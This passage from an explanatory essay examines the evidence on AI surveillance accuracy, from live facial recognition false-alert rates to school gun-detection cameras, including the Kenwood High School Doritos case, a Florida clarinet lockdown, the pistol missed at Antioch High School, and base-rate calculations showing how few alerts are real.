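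The argument is convincing on false alerts. Essex Police lists 16 recent deployments that scanned about 281,000 faces and produced 145 alerts, none of them incorrect. By the same calculation as for miles driven without a death, the true false-alert rate is very probably below 1 in 94,000 faces. That is better than NPL's estimate, possibly because of the changes to the software. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration* describes a Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead that also had no false alerts, but the trial scanned only about 7,500 faces, so it is much weaker evidence. A system with a false-alert rate of 1 in 2,500 would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alerts in a trial of that size.

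The police also decide what counts as an error. Essex counts an alert as false if the operator or an officer finds that it named the wrong person. Of the 145 alerts, 27 led to no recorded successful intervention, so perhaps nobody checked the person's identity face to face in some of those cases. The list includes one "incorrect intervention" at a deployment with no incorrect alerts. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, an error that a test of the software alone would not reveal.

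Ordinary deployments cannot measure how many people on the watchlist the cameras miss, and nine errors are too few to compare groups. Western Australia's police plan to evaluate their trial internally, and the state's information commissioner had no formal role in designing it. Misses are the largest gap in the evidence, and police could measure them quite cheaply by adding volunteers to the watchlist at some routine deployments and having them walk past at different times of day, in rain as well as sunshine, as the British researchers did with actors.

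## Gun detection by school cameras

Hundreds of American schools use software that looks for guns in the images from their ordinary security cameras. When it detects a possible gun, it sends the image to a person, who decides whether to involve the police. Omnilert, one of the main suppliers, has its system in more than 600 schools, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Guns appear in view of school cameras much less often than wanted people appear in crowds, so the share of alerts that are false is likely to be even higher than in live face recognition. A false alert can also be more dangerous, because the police who respond expect to meet someone armed.

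### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software issues an alert |
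| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a county police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed their guns at Allen, made him kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. They found only the empty bag.

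The reviewers had reached the right answer within two minutes. The district sends alerts to other staff only for information, so the principal had no decision to make. But according to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, then paused and enlarged the video. On a phone, users can miss the cancellation message in that view, and the principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

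The reviewers had ruled out the possible gun that the software reported, but the officers who drove to the school heard that someone had a weapon. The district could prevent this by sending each alert only to the reviewers and informing everyone else after the reviewers validate it, but this would delay the wider warning by a minute or two in a real emergency. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and train staff twice a year. Investigators heard that administrators had received training before the system went live, but the district had no attendance records to prove it.

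### The bag, the hand and the clarinet

Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip, rather than to the bag. These explanations overlap, but the fixes may differ. If the bag looked like metal, more training pictures of shiny bags might help. If the hand caused the alert, the network may have learned to detect guns by a shortcut, the hand and arm positions common in pictures of people with guns.

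A second false alert fits the shortcut explanation. On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Seminole County, Florida, went into lockdown after a system from ZeroEyes, another supplier, flagged a student in camouflage clothing who was carrying a clarinet. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) quotes a police report that says he was holding it "in the position of a shouldered rifle". Posture may not have caused the alert, since a clarinet is also long, thin and dark. A developer could test whether posture triggers alerts by photographing people in the same poses with empty hands. A network that relies on posture would also tend to miss guns that people hold in unusual ways.

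Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects, not a person's race or gender. That reasoning does not settle the matter, because face recognition software does not receive race as an input either, yet it produced more false alerts for Black volunteers at low thresholds in the British laboratory test. The district could test for bias directly by comparing false-alert rates between groups of students.

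### The gun that Omnilert's system missed in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's system was running but did not detect his pistol.

The next day a spokesman for the school district said the gunman had been too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert disagrees, and said in a statement to WPLN News that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it was pointing at a different part of the room. WPLN News also reports that a wounded student is suing Omnilert.

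A sharper camera or a better encoder might have detected the pistol if the gunman was in view and just too far away, but no encoder could have if he was out of view. The first explanation suits the district, because distance is a limit of the technology, and the second suits Omnilert, because the district chose which cameras to use. Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later triggered alerts for police officers' drawn guns. Those alerts show that the software was working, but not that it could have detected a pistol at the gunman's distance.

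Partial coverage can matter more than the detector's accuracy. If the software runs on a quarter of a school's cameras and detects 90% of the guns they show, a gun that appears in front of one randomly chosen camera has a 0.25 × 90% = 22.5% chance of being detected.

Even a well-placed camera would probably not have prevented the Antioch shooting. Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in under a second and usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds (Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). The Antioch gunman finished shooting within 17 seconds, and Omnilert believes he kept the pistol hidden until he began. An intruder who approaches carrying a rifle in his hands gives the police more time. The district's spokesman argues that the system would have helped in an attack like the one on Nashville's Covenant School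 in March 2023, when a shooter from outside the school killed six people.

### A pistol thirteen pixels long

A camera image W pixels wide, taken through a lens with field of view θ, shows an object of length s at distance d across about

pixels = W × s / (2 × d × tan(θ/2)).

The table applies this to a 20-centimetre pistol seen from the side through a 90-degree lens. According to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*, ZeroEyes' software works with most cameras that have a resolution of at least 720p. A 720p image is 1,280 pixels wide.

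| Length of the pistol in pixels | 5 metres away | 10 metres | 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720p image | 26 | 13 | 6 |
| 720p image shrunk to 640 pixels wide | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 4K image, 3,840 pixels wide | 77 | 38 | 19 |

The hand covers the grip, so even fewer pixels show the gun itself. A 15-centimetre phone at 10 metres is about 10 pixels long in the 720p image, and blur or compression can remove the details that distinguish it from a pistol. The encoder may lose more detail. The finest features of YOLOv8, the object detector described at the start, each cover 8 by 8 pixels of a 640-pixel image, so a pistol 10 metres away would be shorter than one of these squares.

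A developer can reduce this loss by first finding the people in an image and then examining the area around each one at full resolution. Omnilert's software also searches for people and the objects near them. But when the object itself provides so little information, training strongly favors using posture and clothing as clues. These clues can improve the network's guesses on the training images but still cause errors in a school, where thousands of students hold harmless things in all sorts of ways.

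Real footage of guns in schools is scarce, so companies stage much of the footage they need. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) includes a photograph of the green-screen lab where ZeroEyes trains and tests its software. A green screen lets a developer insert any background, but the light on the actor may not match it, and the actor may hold the gun more visibly than an attacker would. A network trained on such footage can learn to rely on these differences as shortcuts.

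To narrow the gap, ZeroEyes creates unusual views that ordinary datasets lack and studies its false alerts, while Omnilert prefers real images to computer-generated ones, partly so that the network learns to distinguish guns from tools, phones and umbrellas. But real photographs can also be posed. And although a company can add an object such as a clarinet to its training data after it causes a lockdown, nobody can anticipate every object that students will carry.

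### One real alert in 1,300

Suppose a district has 200 schools and each gets one false alert a month, or 2,400 a year in all. Two guns a year appear in view of the cameras, and the software detects 90% of them. The share of alerts that are real is then

(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 2,400) = 0.075%,

or about one in 1,300. Detecting every gun would barely change this, raising it to one in 1,200. Cutting false alerts to a tenth would raise it to one in 134.

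The software in this example is extremely accurate by the usual measure. If each school has 35 cameras and the software checks one image per camera per second, it processes about 605 million images a day. Two hundred false alerts a month is one for every 90 million images.

A test set in which half the images contain guns cannot measure an error rate that low. Suppose a developer tests two detectors on 1,000 images with guns and 1,000 without. Both find 900 of the guns. The first detector raises a false alert on one in 90 million images without guns, and the second on one in 10,000. Most likely neither raises a false alert in the test, so both score 95% accuracy and every alert is correct. In the district, the second detector would wrongly flag about 60,000 images a day. Many would be near-identical images of the same scene, which software could combine into one alert, but the remaining alerts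 would still overwhelm the staff.

A developer would have to test a detector on about 270 million images without guns, and get no false alerts, to show with 95% confidence that the false-alert rate is below one in 90 million images. The calculation is the same one used earlier for miles driven without a death. The images would also have to come from many schools, because a day of footage from one empty corridor is almost the same image repeated.

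Baltimore County's records suggest that real alerts are similarly rare in practice. The inspector general found that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required calling the police. Some of the others may have shown real guns that posed no threat, such as a police officer's, so they were not necessarily all false alerts.

### What the companies have published

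Undark reports that there appears to be no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detection system works, in schools or elsewhere. Omnilert and ZeroEyes don't appear to have published false-alert rates either. For a 2024 review, Brazilian researchers searched about 10,500 papers and found only 13 on computer vision algorithms for detecting weapons in schools and other public places. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied the technology's limits, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

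Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that in 2023, evaluators of ZeroEyes at the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, a government laboratory, complained that the company had given them no accuracy data. They also doubted that the system would work without high-quality images, which many schools' older cameras may not provide.

ZeroEyes reports in *Visual Firearm Detection* that in the first ten months of 2026 it analysed more than 7 trillion frames, sent customers 4,659 notifications and contributed to more than 160 apprehensions. Even if every notification had been wrong, that would be only one false alarm per 1.5 billion frames. A school needs to know how many of the notifications showed a real gun, but the company does not report that number.

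That cannot be determined from the apprehensions either. ZeroEyes counts an apprehension whenever police or security staff stop or detain the person in the alert, even without an arrest or charge. By that definition, handcuffing a student whose bag of Doritos was mistaken for a gun would count. In January 2026 the company announced more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023, but it described these to Undark as "fake and real guns".

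Better figures exist for Evolv's walk-through scanners, which use electromagnetic fields instead of cameras to look for hidden weapons. Gizmodo cites a seven-month trial at a New York hospital in which more than 85% of alerts were false and law enforcement officers caused another 14%. In a 30-day trial in the city's subway, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms. These results show how few alerts are useful when weapons are rare, though they don't measure the accuracy of cameras.

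### The case for a person checking every alert

Vendors reply that software alone does not send in the police. According to ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design* (2025), a trained analyst verifies every alert before the company passes it on. In the invented district, a reviewer who rejects 99% of the false alerts and approves 95% of the real ones would greatly increase the share of passed-on alerts that are real.

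| Alerts per year | False | Real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 2,400 | 1.8 | 0.075% |
| After human review | 24 | 1.7 | 6.7% |

Police would still respond to a false alarm about every two weeks. The reviewer would see a real gun only about once every seven months, after more than a thousand harmless objects, and might become too quick to dismiss alerts. A central team that serves many districts has an advantage because it sees real guns more often.

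Human review can fail before or after the decision to call the police. At Kenwood, the reviewers were right, but the principal did not see their decision. In Florida, if ZeroEyes followed its own procedure, an analyst looked at a clarinet and approved the alert. The analyst sees the same few pixels as the software, and a student in camouflage with a clarinet at his shoulder can mislead a person too. In a flyer on the Iowa legislature's website, ZeroEyes claims that human verification will "ensure no false alerts", which is untrue given the false alert in Florida.

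The vendors' better argument is that a rare true alert could save lives, which could justify many false ones. Suppose each real alert that reaches the police has a one in 10 chance of saving a life, and each false one has a one in 1,000 chance of getting someone killed. The district's system would then save about 0.17 lives a year, and its false alerts would kill about 0.024 people. If a real alert has only a one in 100 chance of saving a life, because most attackers hide the gun until they shoot, the system would save about 0.017 lives a year, slightly fewer than it takes. These estimates leave out lockdowns, whatever else the district could have bought with the money, and the harm to frightened students such as Allen, who is now in therapy, according to his grandfather.

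Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these estimates. Districts and vendors could report many of them from their own logs, including how many alerts reviewers cancelled, how many reached the police, how many showed a real gun, and how long each gun was visible before anyone fired it.
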